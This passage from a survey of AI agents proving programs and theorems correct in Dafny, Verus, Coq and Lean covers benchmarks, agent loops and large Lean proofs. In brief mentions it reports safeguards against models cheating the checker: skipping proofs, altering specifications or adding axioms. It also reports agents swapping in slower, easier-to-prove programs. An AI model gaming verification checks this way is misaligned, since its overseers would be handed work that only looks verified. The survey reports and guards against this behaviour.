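| Grok Code | 53.0% | 15.5% | 4.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 42.0% | 16.6% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.2% | 9.8% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.2% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
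| Any of the nine | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

The best single model was Claude Opus 4.1 in Dafny and GPT-5 in Verus and Lean. The union improves on these models proportionally more in the harder languages, with the gain rising from about a fifth in Dafny to a half in Lean. The headline rates therefore understate the relative gap between the languages. The union in Dafny is about three times the union in Lean, but the best single model in Dafny scored nearly four times as high as the best in Lean.

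The choice of model also matters much more in Lean. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, did as well as GPT-5 in Dafny but solved only about a third as many tasks in Lean.

On the separate FVAPPS tasks in Lean, GPT-5 solved 38.0% and the union solved 41.8%. Including these tasks would have raised the Lean union from 27% to about 36%, although their weaker specifications make that figure less meaningful. Dougherty and Mehta's *Proving the Coding Interview*, which introduced FVAPPS earlier in 2025, reports that Claude Sonnet proved 30% of 406 theorems from 100 of these tasks and Gemini proved 18%. The two sets of results don't establish a trend for Lean, because Dougherty and Mehta counted single theorems, which average about four per task, while Bursuc and colleagues counted whole tasks.

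Bursuc and colleagues also tested whether models did better when given a plain-language description of the task. On the VERINA tasks, the description made no significant difference in Dafny or Verus, and average scores were slightly lower with it. The models could apparently work out what to write from the formal specification alone. The length of the specification also had little bearing on success, but longer solutions failed more often. The tasks are still small, with most solutions under 100 lines, compared with 8,700 lines of C code in seL4.

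### Why the languages differ

Dafny may have scored higher because its tasks were easier. Bursuc and colleagues give union rates for each source, so the languages can be compared on roughly the same material.

| Source | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified Cogen | 95.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| HumanEval | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |
| VERINA | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| APPS | 83.0% | 38.8% | 38.5% |
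| NumPy, larger set | 77.9% | 55.8% | 7.6% |
| NumPy, smaller set | 75.9% | 37.9% | 52.5% |
| DafnyBench | 71.9% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| BigNum | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

Dafny has the highest rate on every source, including Verified Cogen, which was originally in Verus, and VERINA, which was originally in Lean. A different mix of sources therefore cannot explain its lead. (Weighted by the number of tasks, the Dafny column averages about 80% and not the published 82.2%. The paper does not explain the difference, which is too small to affect the comparison.)

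The gap between Verus and Lean is less certain. The two are practically equal on APPS and DafnyBench, and Lean is ahead on the smaller NumPy set. Much of Lean's deficit comes from HumanEval and the larger NumPy set. Without those two sets, at least one model solves about 80% of the tasks in Dafny, 42% in Verus and 36% in Lean.

The HumanEval tasks differ between Lean and Dafny. The Lean specifications come from CLEVER and the Dafny ones do not, and Bursuc and colleagues cite CLEVER as an example of specifications that reveal little of the program. One CLEVER task concerns a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous four. The specification defines the sequence by rules that a computer cannot run, so a model cannot copy them as the program. GPT-5 solved this task by writing a program that keeps track of four consecutive numbers and proving by induction that all four obey the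 rules. Most attempts at HumanEval in Lean failed, however, and the specifications as well as the languages probably contribute to the gap between 93% and 8%.

Faulty translations also affect some comparisons. In the Verus version of DafnyBench, 150 of the 440 tasks have problems with ghost types, the types reserved for specifications. Even if all 150 were among the failures, removing them would raise the Verus success rate only to about 53%, still well below Dafny's 72%. In the Lean version of BigNum, 49 of the 62 tasks rely on definitions that nobody filled in, so the 12.9% success rate there is little evidence of ability.

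Another possible cause is Dafny's solver, which verified more than a quarter of the DafnyBench programs with no annotations. The results for weaker models fit this explanation. DeepSeek V3.1 solved 36% of the tasks in Dafny and almost none in Lean, as expected if the solver made up for what the model could not do. But Verus also relies on an automatic solver, and on most sources its scores were closer to Lean's than to Dafny's, which suggests that a solver alone is not enough.

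Verus has other requirements that may offset part of the solver's benefit. In the binary addition task, the Dafny program works on a sequence of unbounded integers, and the specification refers to that sequence directly. The Verus program works on a vector of 8-bit machine integers, which the specification has to convert into a mathematical sequence before stating anything about its value. The model has to distinguish the two kinds of value and also rule out overflow. Bursuc and colleagues did not test how much each complication lowers the score, for example by running Verus tasks with the overflow checks removed.

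They also suggest that models had seen less Verus than Dafny, since Verus is newer. They did not count how much of each language was in the training data, which model developers generally do not publish. The two NumPy sets provide indirect evidence that familiarity matters. In Dafny, models did about equally well on both. In Lean, the union solved 52.5% of the smaller set and 7.6% of the larger one, and GPT-5 dropped from 45.8% to 5.1%. The larger set's specifications use `mvcgen`, a feature that had only recently been added to Lean and that turns a claim about a program into separate goals to prove. Lean's smaller amount of automation cannot explain the drop by itself, because the same models were using Lean on both sets. However, the sets cover different functions, and the new feature may have been hard to use for reasons other than its novelty.

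Zhao and colleagues later compared the three languages on matching specifications of the same algorithms. In Dafny, models could concentrate on the logic of the program, but in Verus and Lean they kept getting the syntax and the meaning of the language's constructs wrong. This supports the view that part of the gap comes from difficulty writing the languages correctly, separate from any difficulty with the proofs.

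For Lean, Bursuc and colleagues think the main cause is that models learned it mostly from mathematical theorems, not from proofs about programs. *VERINA* (Ye, 2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. With one try per task, OpenAI's o3 model wrote correct Lean code for 72.6% of the tasks but succeeded with only 4.9% of the proofs. The model could evidently program in Lean but had difficulty proving things about programs. However, the same result would follow if such proofs were simply long and laborious without a solver. Training a model on Lean proofs about programs and measuring the improvement would help separate the two explanations, but the vericoding paper contains no such experiment.

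The test format probably also put Lean at a disadvantage. A person writing a Lean proof can read the open goal after every tactic, but the models had to write a complete answer each time and received information about the state of the proof at most five times per task. This matters less in Dafny, where the solver handles the intermediate steps. Letting a model run Lean after every step would remove this handicap without changing the model.

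## From late 2025 to mid-2026, agents that prove lemmas and whole repositories

Coding agents removed this handicap. An agent can run Lean as often as its budget allows, read the open goals, search the library and edit several files before it submits an answer. Software companies built these agents for ordinary programming, but people who verify programs soon tried them on proofs.

### An agent with a project manager

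*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 blog post from the formal-methods company Galois, gives an early account of using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to formalise a 2009 research paper in Lean. The paper, which the post's author co-wrote, contains a model of concurrent programs, rules about what each part of a program may do while others are running, and a logic for proving that the parts obey the rules.

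The author had first tried models trained to prove single Lean theorems, but they did not help much. Formalisation also requires deciding which concepts the theory needs, expressing them in Lean, breaking large theorems into lemmas and working out why Lean rejects something. Claude Code could do some of this work. For example, when one theorem turned out to be false because of its underlying data type, the agent replaced that type throughout the project, although it needed a second attempt under close supervision.

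The author describes the human role as "project manager". Claude Code wrote a plan, and the author told it when to start each stage, judged the results and corrected its course. About halfway through the plan, the project had 2,535 lines of Lean, including about 1,232 lines of proof, and the author had written almost none of them.

Claude Code occasionally completed a large task on the first try. More often its first version went in the right direction but needed further rounds, and fairly often it got stuck and kept trying similar things. The worst mistakes were rare misunderstandings that Lean could not detect, which the agent wrote into its comments and later relied on. Undoing them took so long that the author thinks the project was probably slower than working by hand, although nobody timed the work done by hand. The author was also less confident in the definitions than in the theorems,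 because Lean cannot check whether a definition matches the paper.

### The steps of the agent loop

Claude Code and similar agents go through roughly these steps to prove something:

1. Read the project. The agent finds the statement, the definitions it depends on and the lemmas that are already available. It often looks for a similar lemma and adapts its proof, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*.
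2. Write a draft. For a large theorem, the agent may first write only the statements of the lemmas, with `sorry` in place of each proof, so that Lean can check that the statements are well formed.
3. Run the checker.
4. Read the error message and the goal that was open when the proof failed.
5. Revise the draft. The agent may change the failing step, search the library for a missing fact, split off the difficult part as a separate lemma, or drop the approach and start again.
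6. Return to step 3, until the checker accepts the proof or the budget runs out.

The following faulty Coq proof is adapted from an example in *Harnessing Code Agents*. It is meant to show that if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold.

```
Lemma swap (P Q : Prop) : P /\ Q -> Q /\ P.
Proof.
  intros [HP HQ].
  split.
  - exact HP.
  - exact HQ.
Qed.
```

The `intros` line names the two assumptions, HP for P and HQ for Q. The `split` line divides the goal in two, with Q first. The next line tries to use HP to prove Q, but HP is a proof of P. Coq stops there, and the harness returns the line number, the error and the open goal, Q. The agent can then see that it needs HQ, whereas it would have to guess if it were told only that the proof had failed.

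More detailed feedback seems to help. Midway through the Galois project, the author installed an add-on that let the agent query the state of a proof and run small pieces of test code, and the agent became noticeably better at proving theorems. Agents also spend much of their effort on ordinary file work. In *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, about 39% of Claude Code's tool calls read, searched or edited files, and most of the rest ran Lean or searched its library.

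An agent also needs to remember what it has tried. The harness in *Harnessing Code Agents* continues the same conversation after each failure, so the model can see its earlier attempts and errors. It starts a new conversation after at most six lemmas, because a long history slows the model down and distracts it.

### All the lemmas of a library

Aria, the system in *Harnessing Code Agents*, combines this harness with Claude Code and the model Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers tested it mainly on Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about concurrent programs using separation logic, which lets a proof deal with separate regions of memory independently. They deleted the proof of every lemma in Iris's four core modules and kept the statements. Aria had no access to the internet or to earlier versions of the files.

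They also tested Aria on RustBelt, which uses Iris to verify parts of Rust's standard library; on reglang, a Coq library about regular languages; and on part of an unfinished translation of Iris into Lean.

| Library | Lemmas | Proved | Proved on the first attempt | Most retries for one lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris core | 4,257 | all | 79.2% | 28 |
| RustBelt | 217 | all | 73% | 13 |
| reglang | 318 | all | 75.5% | 6 |
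| Iris in Lean | 72 | all | 90.3% | 1 |

Earlier provers had done far worse. Rango, from 2025, proved 32.0% of the theorems in the Coq benchmark CoqStoq and only about one in eight of those from reglang. However, Aria had a lot of time. It spent 380 hours on the Iris core, averaging about five minutes per lemma, and needed 5.8 hours for one lemma in reglang.

The Iris proofs have been public for years, so the model may have seen them in training. The researchers reply that Aria's proofs differ from the published ones, except for trivial one-line proofs. The 72 Lean lemmas are better evidence, since nobody had yet proved them in Lean. Coq proofs of the corresponding facts were available, though, so part of the work may have been closer to translation.

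A more important limitation is that experts had already worked out which lemmas to prove. Dividing the material into more lemmas seems to make them easier to prove. The Lean version of Iris has 72 lemmas where the Coq version has 49 for the same material, and Aria proved 90.3% of the Lean lemmas on the first attempt, compared with 75.5% of the Coq ones. The change of language may account for some of the difference.

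### CLEVER

CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of 161 small programming problems, gives the model less to start from. The model reads a description in ordinary language, writes a specification and proves it equivalent to a reference specification written by a person. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference specification. In the original 2025 evaluation, the best systems completed all of these steps for one problem, with a limit of 600 seconds.

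*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three agents on the same problems. Each agent had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of one hour for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and four hours for the open model Kimi K2.5, which ran more slowly. All three could query Lean's open goals and search its library, and they received the same written advice on writing Lean proofs.

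| Agent and model | Program proved, all 161 problems | Program proved, 78 sound problems | Full CLEVER criterion, all 161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results in 2025 | 14 | not reported | 1 |
| OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 | 77 | 53 | 35 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 104 | 70 | 55 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 105 | 72 | 56 |

The full criterion also requires a proof that the two specifications are equivalent. Claude Code reached 59 on this measure when it could submit up to four specifications per problem. The rise from 1 to 56 reflects newer models, better tools and more time, but the experiment did not measure the effect of each separately.

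The 78 sound problems are those whose reference specification and other fixed parts were correct. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. Fifteen of the faulty specifications state that the input is valid and the output is correct, when they should state that the output is correct if the input is valid. No program can satisfy such a specification for an invalid input. Two other problems depend on open questions in mathematics. A complete solution to one of them would essentially require proving the Collatz conjecture.

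On the sound problems, GPT-5.4 proved 92.3% of its programs correct and Opus 4.6 proved 89.7%, so CLEVER can no longer separate the best agents on this task. Sosso and colleagues also report a success rate of up to 96.2% when agents proved programs against specifications the agents had written. That figure is less certain because the agents themselves judged whether a specification was a reasonable reading of the description.

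Training on CLEVER is unlikely to explain much of the result, even though the benchmark had been public for about a year. It includes complete correctness proofs for only four problems. An agent that had memorised the reference specifications would have reproduced their errors, but these agents mostly rejected them.

Claude Code's median proof attempt took 6.7 minutes and cost $1.17, while attempts that ran for the full hour cost about $11. Running tools took about a fifth of the time, so faster models would save more time than a faster checker.

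### AxDafny

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a language model proposes a complete Dafny file. Simple checks confirm that the specification is intact and that the file contains no command for skipping a proof. Dafny then tries to verify the file, and another model looks for subtler ways of cheating. If any step fails, the first model receives the feedback, its previous attempt and a notebook of lessons from all earlier attempts. It may make up to twenty attempts.

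With Gemini 3.1 Pro, AxDafny verified 725 of the 782 DafnyBench programs, or 92.7%. Breen and colleagues describe this as 6.5 points above the best published result, which they give as 86.2% for DafnyPro, another 2026 system. They omit the 89.2% that Bursuc and colleagues reported for Claude Opus 4.1 with ten attempts and a simpler loop. Compared with that result, the gain was 3.5 points in nine months, and the number of unverified programs fell from about 84 to 57.

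Models had little room left to improve on DafnyBench, so Breen and colleagues also made a harder benchmark from 250 programming competition problems. The model receives the problem in ordinary language and a Dafny specification, and has to write the program and whatever Dafny needs to verify it.

| Difficulty | Problems | GPT-5.5, one attempt | AxDafny, up to twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 13% | 75% |
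| Medium | 100 | 14% | 52% |
| Hard | 50 | 4% | 28% |
| All | 250 | 11.6% | 56.4% |

On DafnyBench, most of the improvement came within the first five attempts. On the new benchmark the pass rate was still rising later in the run, probably because there was more to get right.

### How much of the gain came from the model

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, which repeated part of the vericoding test with 2026 models, provides the clearest evidence on this for Lean. Closed models from American companies scored about the same as their predecessors when tested with Bursuc and colleagues' method and without extended reasoning. In an agent loop with a search tool for Lean's mathematical library, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of the same 423 tasks within 50 calls to the model. Testing the newer models only with the earlier method could therefore have shown almost no progress.

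The loop did not need an elaborate search strategy. The thesis also tested a design in which a coordinating model started several agents and chose which to continue. This design solved more medium-difficulty tasks with fewer tokens, but the plain loop did better on the hardest ones, where long, uninterrupted work was more useful.

DafnyBench shows a similar effect. On the first attempt, the best models of 2024 passed about 54% of the programs, and GPT-5.5, two years newer, passed 54.6% at its medium reasoning setting. The 2024 models gained about 14 points from nine further attempts, whereas GPT-5.5 gained 34 points in AxDafny and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24. AxDafny allows more attempts and keeps notes, but most of its gain came early, so the newer models were probably also better at using Dafny's feedback, which a single-attempt score doesn't measure.

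The same model can prove considerably more with additional tools. Before their main study, Sosso and colleagues gave two agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 the 183 correct problems in the Lean benchmark VERINA, with the programs and specifications supplied. Claude Code proved 136, while Numina-Lean-Agent, which adds tools to Claude Code for searching the library and discussing the proof, proved 159. In Dafny, DafnyPro's score fell from 86.2% to 76.2% when its developers removed a human-compiled library of proof hints.

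Aria's developers instead kept the harness and replaced the model. They tested the open model Kimi K2.6 on 40 Iris lemmas with short proofs. It proved all of them, as Opus 4.7 had, but took about seven times as long. Kimi often failed on lemmas that needed more than about 50 lines of proof, even after 30 retries, whereas Opus 4.7 wrote proofs of more than 200 lines. More attempts can make up for a weaker model on short proofs, but apparently much less so on long ones.

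### The claims for Aleph

In a May press release, Logical Intelligence (2026) announced top scores for its agent Aleph on four benchmarks, two of which test software verification. The company claims 94% on VeriSoftBench, a set of 500 proof tasks from open-source Lean projects, compared with 69% for Harmonic's prover Aristotle and 65% for Gemini 3 Pro. It also claims 100% on VERINA and says that VERINA's developers confirmed this score, but it mentions no such confirmation for VeriSoftBench.

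The announcement gives no budget or number of attempts for any system, so the 25-point lead over Aristotle may partly reflect more computing time. Sosso and colleagues found errors in six VERINA problems. Aleph could still have earned a perfect score if it worked on a corrected version or wrote its own programs, but Logical Intelligence does not state which version or task it used. Numina-Lean-Agent solved 87% of the correct problems with an older model, so a score close to 100% is plausible.

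### Whole repositories

Most of these benchmarks set one lemma or one small program at a time, but real software consists of many parts that depend on each other. DafnyComp, a 2025 benchmark that Breen and colleagues mention, tests models on specifications and annotations across multiple Dafny programs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) goes further and tests agents on whole repositories, the collections of files that make up a software project.

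Vero has 43 projects in Lean, 30 translated from Python and 13 from Dafny, Verus or Coq. They include a library for scheduling recurring tasks, a JSON parser and a verified storage system. Together they have 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove. None of the Lean proofs had been public. In one mode the agent writes the functions and the proofs, and in the other it receives the functions and writes only the proofs. A project counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification within 90 minutes.

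| Agent and model | Solved, code and proof | Solved, proof only | Cost, code and proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 | $2,865 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 8 of 43 | 10 of 43 | $1,983 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5, medium reasoning setting | 2 of 43 | 6 of 43 | $928 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5 | 2 of 43 | 2 of 43 | $633 |

The two GPT-5.5 rows use the same harness. With the higher reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 solved 27 projects instead of 2, at about three times the cost. The time limit also affected the ranking. Opus 4.8 was still writing proofs when its time ran out, and it had never attempted most of the specifications it failed.

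At the highest setting, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 63% of the projects. Some gap is inevitable, because a single missing proof leaves a project incomplete, but this gap is far smaller than it would be if failures were random, because they are concentrated in a few projects. With random failures, the chance of completing an average project of 63 specifications would be 0.873 to the power of 63, or about one in 5,000. No agent proved any of the 82 specifications in a project on the construction of the real numbers, and ten projects were not completed by any agent in either mode.

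In both modes, all four agents proved the same 17 of the 23 specifications for a digital piggy bank contract on a blockchain, and none proved the other six. Each of the 17 describes one call to the contract, for example that an attempt to deposit a negative amount fails. The other six describe every state the blockchain can reach, or a whole sequence of events. One of them requires that the contract's recorded balance always match the money it holds. To prove this, an agent has to find an invariant that every possible call preserves, like the loop invariant in `Largest` but for a whole system. Such invariants took up most of the effort in an important part of the seL4 proof.

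Success also falls as proofs need more layers of lemmas. Ye and colleagues counted the layers of extra lemmas that GPT-5.5 had written for each specification in the projects it solved in proof-only mode. They then checked how often the other runs proved the same specifications.

| Layers of extra lemmas | Proved, code and proof | Proved, proof only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 80.1% |
| Four or more | 50.6% | 39.1% |

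These rates come from projects that at least one agent had completed, so they leave out the hardest material. In successful runs, extra lemmas typically made up more than 70% of the proof text, and nearly all of those runs used at least one lemma for several specifications. References to other modules had little effect on the failure rate. Specifications were harder when they used definitions that the agent had to work through, or when they called the same function repeatedly.

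This helps explain why Aria got a perfect score on Iris while agents left some Vero projects unfinished. Experts had already arranged the thousands of lemmas in Iris so that each could use the ones before it, whereas the agents in Vero received only the final specifications and had to find the lemmas themselves. Aria could also spend hours on a single lemma, while the agents in Vero had 90 minutes for a whole project. Ye and colleagues doubt that more proof attempts alone would complete the remaining projects, because the missing proofs often depend on the same few invariants. Nine of the 16 projects that GPT-5.5 left unfinished in code-and-proof mode had more than ten unproved specifications.

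### Programs chosen because they are easier to prove

Ye and colleagues found five cases, across three projects, in which an agent working in Vero's code-and-proof mode replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. The agents proved all 250 specifications in these cases, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code. The simpler programs were less efficient.

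Results for munkres, a library that assigns workers to tasks at the lowest total cost, look like an example. Three of the four agents proved all 19 specifications for their own programs but only 12 for the original one. A program that tried every assignment would also give the right answer but would become unusably slow as the number of workers grew.

A verified program can still be too slow, and competition problems reveal this because they have time limits. Breen and colleagues converted AxDafny's verified programs into Python and ran them on the original tests. Of the programs for easy problems, 32 of 75 passed, as did 6 of 52 for medium problems. All the failures were due to time or memory limits, and none to wrong answers. Some of the delay comes from the way Dafny translates its data types into Python, but the specifications also didn't cover speed, so a slow program could satisfy them.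 A customer who needed a fast program would have to include speed in the specification or test for it separately.

In Vero, letting agents write their own code helped only the strongest agent overall. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting solved eight projects only when it wrote the code itself, and six others only when it was given the code. Opus 4.8 proved 360 fewer specifications when it also had to write the functions, largely because it started its proofs later. The agents usually settled on a program in the first half of the run and, when a proof got stuck, kept working on the proof instead of changing the code.

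## Mathematical proof in Lean from 2024 to 2026 and what carries over to software

Bursuc and colleagues suspected that models did poorly on Lean programs in 2025 because they had learned Lean mostly from mathematics. AI provers went from solving almost none of a set of university-level competition math problems in Lean in mid-2024 to writing mathematical proofs of more than ten million lines in late 2026. This was much faster improvement than on DafnyBench over the same period, but it helps predict progress in software verification only if the ability carries over to proofs about programs.

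### PutnamBench

The Putnam Competition is an annual mathematics exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, and its median score is typically zero out of 120. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) states several hundred of its problems as Lean theorems, without proofs. One of the easiest is to show that every composite number ab, where a and b are integers greater than 1, equals xy + xz + yz + 1 for some positive integers x, y and z. The only idea needed is to choose x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1, after which Lean's automatic tactics can do the algebra. GPT-4o found this proof, but Tsoukalas (2024) reported in July 2024 that the methods tested so far had solved only one of the 640 Lean problems.

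The table lists the best results since then. The number of problems has changed slightly and is now 672. The dates from February to September 2025 are those of the papers that introduced the systems.

| Date | System | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Any method tested at launch | 1 | 0.2% |
| February 2025 | Self-play Theorem Prover | 8 | 1.2% |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 7.1% |
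| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 331 | 50.4% |
| September 2025 | Hilbert | 462 | 70.0% |
| December 2025 | Aleph | 637 | 94.8% |
| January 2026 | Aleph | 668 | 99.4% |
| August 2026 | Aleph | 672 | 100% |

The results from February to September 2025 come from *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench* on Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark scores. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) gives the same percentages for Seed-Prover and Hilbert, and lists the top score on PutnamBench's own leaderboard as 100% in October 2026.

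The share rose from under 2% to 99.4% in about eleven months, but Logical Intelligence reported the 99.4% for its own product, Aleph. The company has published its results in successive versions of a web page, including Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025). It submitted them to the benchmark's creators for verification before the results appeared on the leaderboard. Ganguly and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services, later solved 669 problems with their own system, which is separate evidence that AI can score this high.

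Larger budgets explain much of the last part of the rise. In its first run, with a limit of $100 per problem, Logical Intelligence solved 500 of 660 problems, only 38 more than Hilbert. A second run with a $300 limit added 137 problems and a third with a $1,000 limit added 31, according to Logical Intelligence. The last four problems raised the total bill by about $4,300, to $49,714. On average, Aleph took about six hours and ran Lean 2,538 times per proof.

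Aleph also found 28 problems whose Lean statement did not match the original English. Logical Intelligence checked the corrections by hand, and the benchmark's authors accepted them all.

PutnamBench can no longer distinguish between the best systems. A newer public leaderboard on the Lean website uses harder problems, most of which already have a published solution in ordinary mathematical language. In early September 2026, Axiom Prover, from the start-up Axiom Math, led the leaderboard with 264 problems solved.

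### Fermat's Last Theorem

A competition problem needs a proof of perhaps a few thousand lines. In September 2026 Anthropic published a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof of the theorem in 1995. His proof is 129 pages long and relies on a lot of earlier work, most of which nobody had yet written in Lean.

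Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had started a community project to formalise the proof in 2024, and mathematicians expected it to take years. The project's plan for its first phase alone is 86 pages long. Claude finished a complete proof in 11 days.

Claude's first attempts failed. Several agents made some early progress, but they soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who ran the experiment, then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that he and colleagues at Columbia University had designed. It changed the work in three ways:

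- The agents shared a graph of theorem statements, which recorded which theorems depended on which. They used it to choose what to prove next, so an agent did not have to remember the whole project and many agents could work at once.
- Prove2Me kept statements and proofs in separate files, which made Lean faster to run.
- Each statement had a description in ordinary language, so an agent could search for an existing result instead of proving it again.

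Dozens of agents worked this way, following Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's proof. Peng occasionally told them which part to do first. They proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. The model, an internal one roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, produced about six billion tokens of output, or around 200,000 per theorem.

Lean accepted the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms, the statements it accepts without proof. This matters because an agent that could add its own axioms could prove anything. A separate program called a comparator confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Buzzard, who saw the proof before publication, said it makes no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics. The figures for time, tokens and human involvement are Anthropic's own,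 but the proof is public, so anyone with enough computing power can check it.

Comparing the agents' 11 days with the human project's several years is too simple. The agents built on Mathlib, which people had spent years writing, and their proof is more than five times as long as that library. Few people will ever read much of the proof, but Buzzard regards material of this kind as robust enough for others to build on.

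The most relevant difference for software verification is who wrote the statements to be proved. Experts had already written the statements that Aria proved in the Iris library. Claude's agents wrote most of their own statements and definitions, although they had a published proof to guide them.

### The Stacks Project and the Riemann Hypothesis

Two projects of similar size followed in November 2026. The Stacks Project is an online reference on algebra and geometry that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom Math's agents translated the reference's roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. The company organized the agents in a loose hierarchy, and they found many of their own tasks.

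The claim for Stacks is harder to check than the claim for Fermat's Last Theorem, where only the final statement had to match and Mathlib already contained it. Every definition and theorem in a translated reference work has to mean the same as the original text, and Lean cannot confirm that. Mehta names nobody outside Axiom who has compared the translation with the original.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. This time there was no existing proof to translate. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and directed the search towards certain approaches, and that Claude far surpassed him in the final stages. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge says he does not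 yet understand all its arguments.

Other people checked this proof much more thoroughly than the one for Stacks. A day after the announcement, the Mathlib Initiative and the non-profit that develops Lean certified the statement and the proof using Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean's kernel has had bugs, so using several checkers was a sensible precaution. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately compiled all 175,187 files and found no axioms beyond the standard three. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

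The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided by early December whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president saying the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The mathematician James Maynard was excited by the result but pointed out that no human fully understands the proof yet.

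### What software adds

In Lean, a claim about a program is a theorem like any other, so the same agent loop and harness can be used for both mathematics and software verification. Logical Intelligence tuned Aleph for proofs about code and then found that it also did very well on competition mathematics.

*Goedel-Code-Prover* gives three reasons why skill in mathematics might still not be enough to prove programs correct. One is that textbooks and online discussions explain many mathematical proofs, but very little text explains how to prove a program correct, so models have fewer examples of how to break such a proof into parts.

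Another reason is that every program defines its own functions, and no library has lemmas about them. The paper's main example is a program that finds the one number that occurs only once in a list. It uses a helper function that collects all copies of a given number. Before the prover can use Mathlib's lemmas about counting, it has to show that the length of the helper's output equals the number of copies in the list. The full proof needs six lemmas and more than 130 lines, although the program is very simple.

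The last reason is that mathematical proofs often rely on tactics for algebra and inequalities, while proofs about programs more often use induction over lists and reasoning about machine integers.

The proofs of late 2026 weaken the first two reasons. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had to build a very large library first, and Claude and Alpöge had no published proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to follow. However, both efforts had far more computation than a software benchmark allows, and a mathematician chose some of the directions in the Riemann Hypothesis work.

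Other differences come from the software itself. Many programs change stored values as they run, so a prover has to track what is true at each point, whereas a value in a mathematical theorem stays the same throughout the proof. A proof about a program that uses a disk or a network also needs a model of how those devices behave, and no proof assistant can check that model against the real device. The seL4 team, for example, had to assume that the hardware worked correctly.

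Specifications are also less settled than mathematical statements. Mathlib contained accepted statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis before anyone proved them in Lean. For a new program, someone usually has to decide what it should do and may later change that decision. Benchmarks in both fields contain errors, but about half of CLEVER's specifications have them, whereas Aleph's run led to corrections in only 28 of PutnamBench's 672 problems. VERINA has far fewer errors than CLEVER, so careful authors can avoid most such errors in software too.

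### Provers tested on both

The first direct tests showed little transfer. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan et al., 2026) tested provers on verification conditions, the logical statements that a verifier generates from a program and its annotations. For `Largest`, one such condition is that each pass of the loop preserves the invariants. Xu and colleagues took 600 conditions from existing verification projects, half of them about C code from sources such as the Linux kernel and the Contiki operating system. They translated the conditions into Lean, Isabelle and Rocq using fixed rules written by experts.

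The assertions and lemmas that people had added to help automatic solvers were removed to make the conditions harder to prove. A combination of five solvers could still prove 22% of the 600 conditions. The best model trained for theorem proving proved 2.08% with one attempt, and the general model o4-mini-high proved 1.19%. The AI provers of 2025 were much worse on these conditions than the ordinary solvers they were supposed to help.

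*Goedel-Code-Prover* found a smaller gap on 427 tasks from VERINA, CLEVER and *AlgoVeri*. The best of four provers trained on large collections of formal proofs solved 23.8% with 128 attempts per task. One of the four, Goedel-Prover-V2, had solved 92.6% of miniF2F but only 13% of PutnamBench, a harder set of competition problems. A high score on school-level mathematics was evidently a poor predictor of success on even small programs.

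A model that the researchers trained on program proofs solved 62.0% of the same tasks. It had only 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, compared with 671 billion for the largest of the four provers. This looks like strong evidence that provers need training on software, but the smaller model also used a search that split each goal into lemmas and kept revising their proofs. The researchers replaced parts of the system on VERINA to see what each contributed:

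| Model that splits the goal | Model that proves the lemmas | VERINA tasks proved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini-3 Flash | 19.6% |
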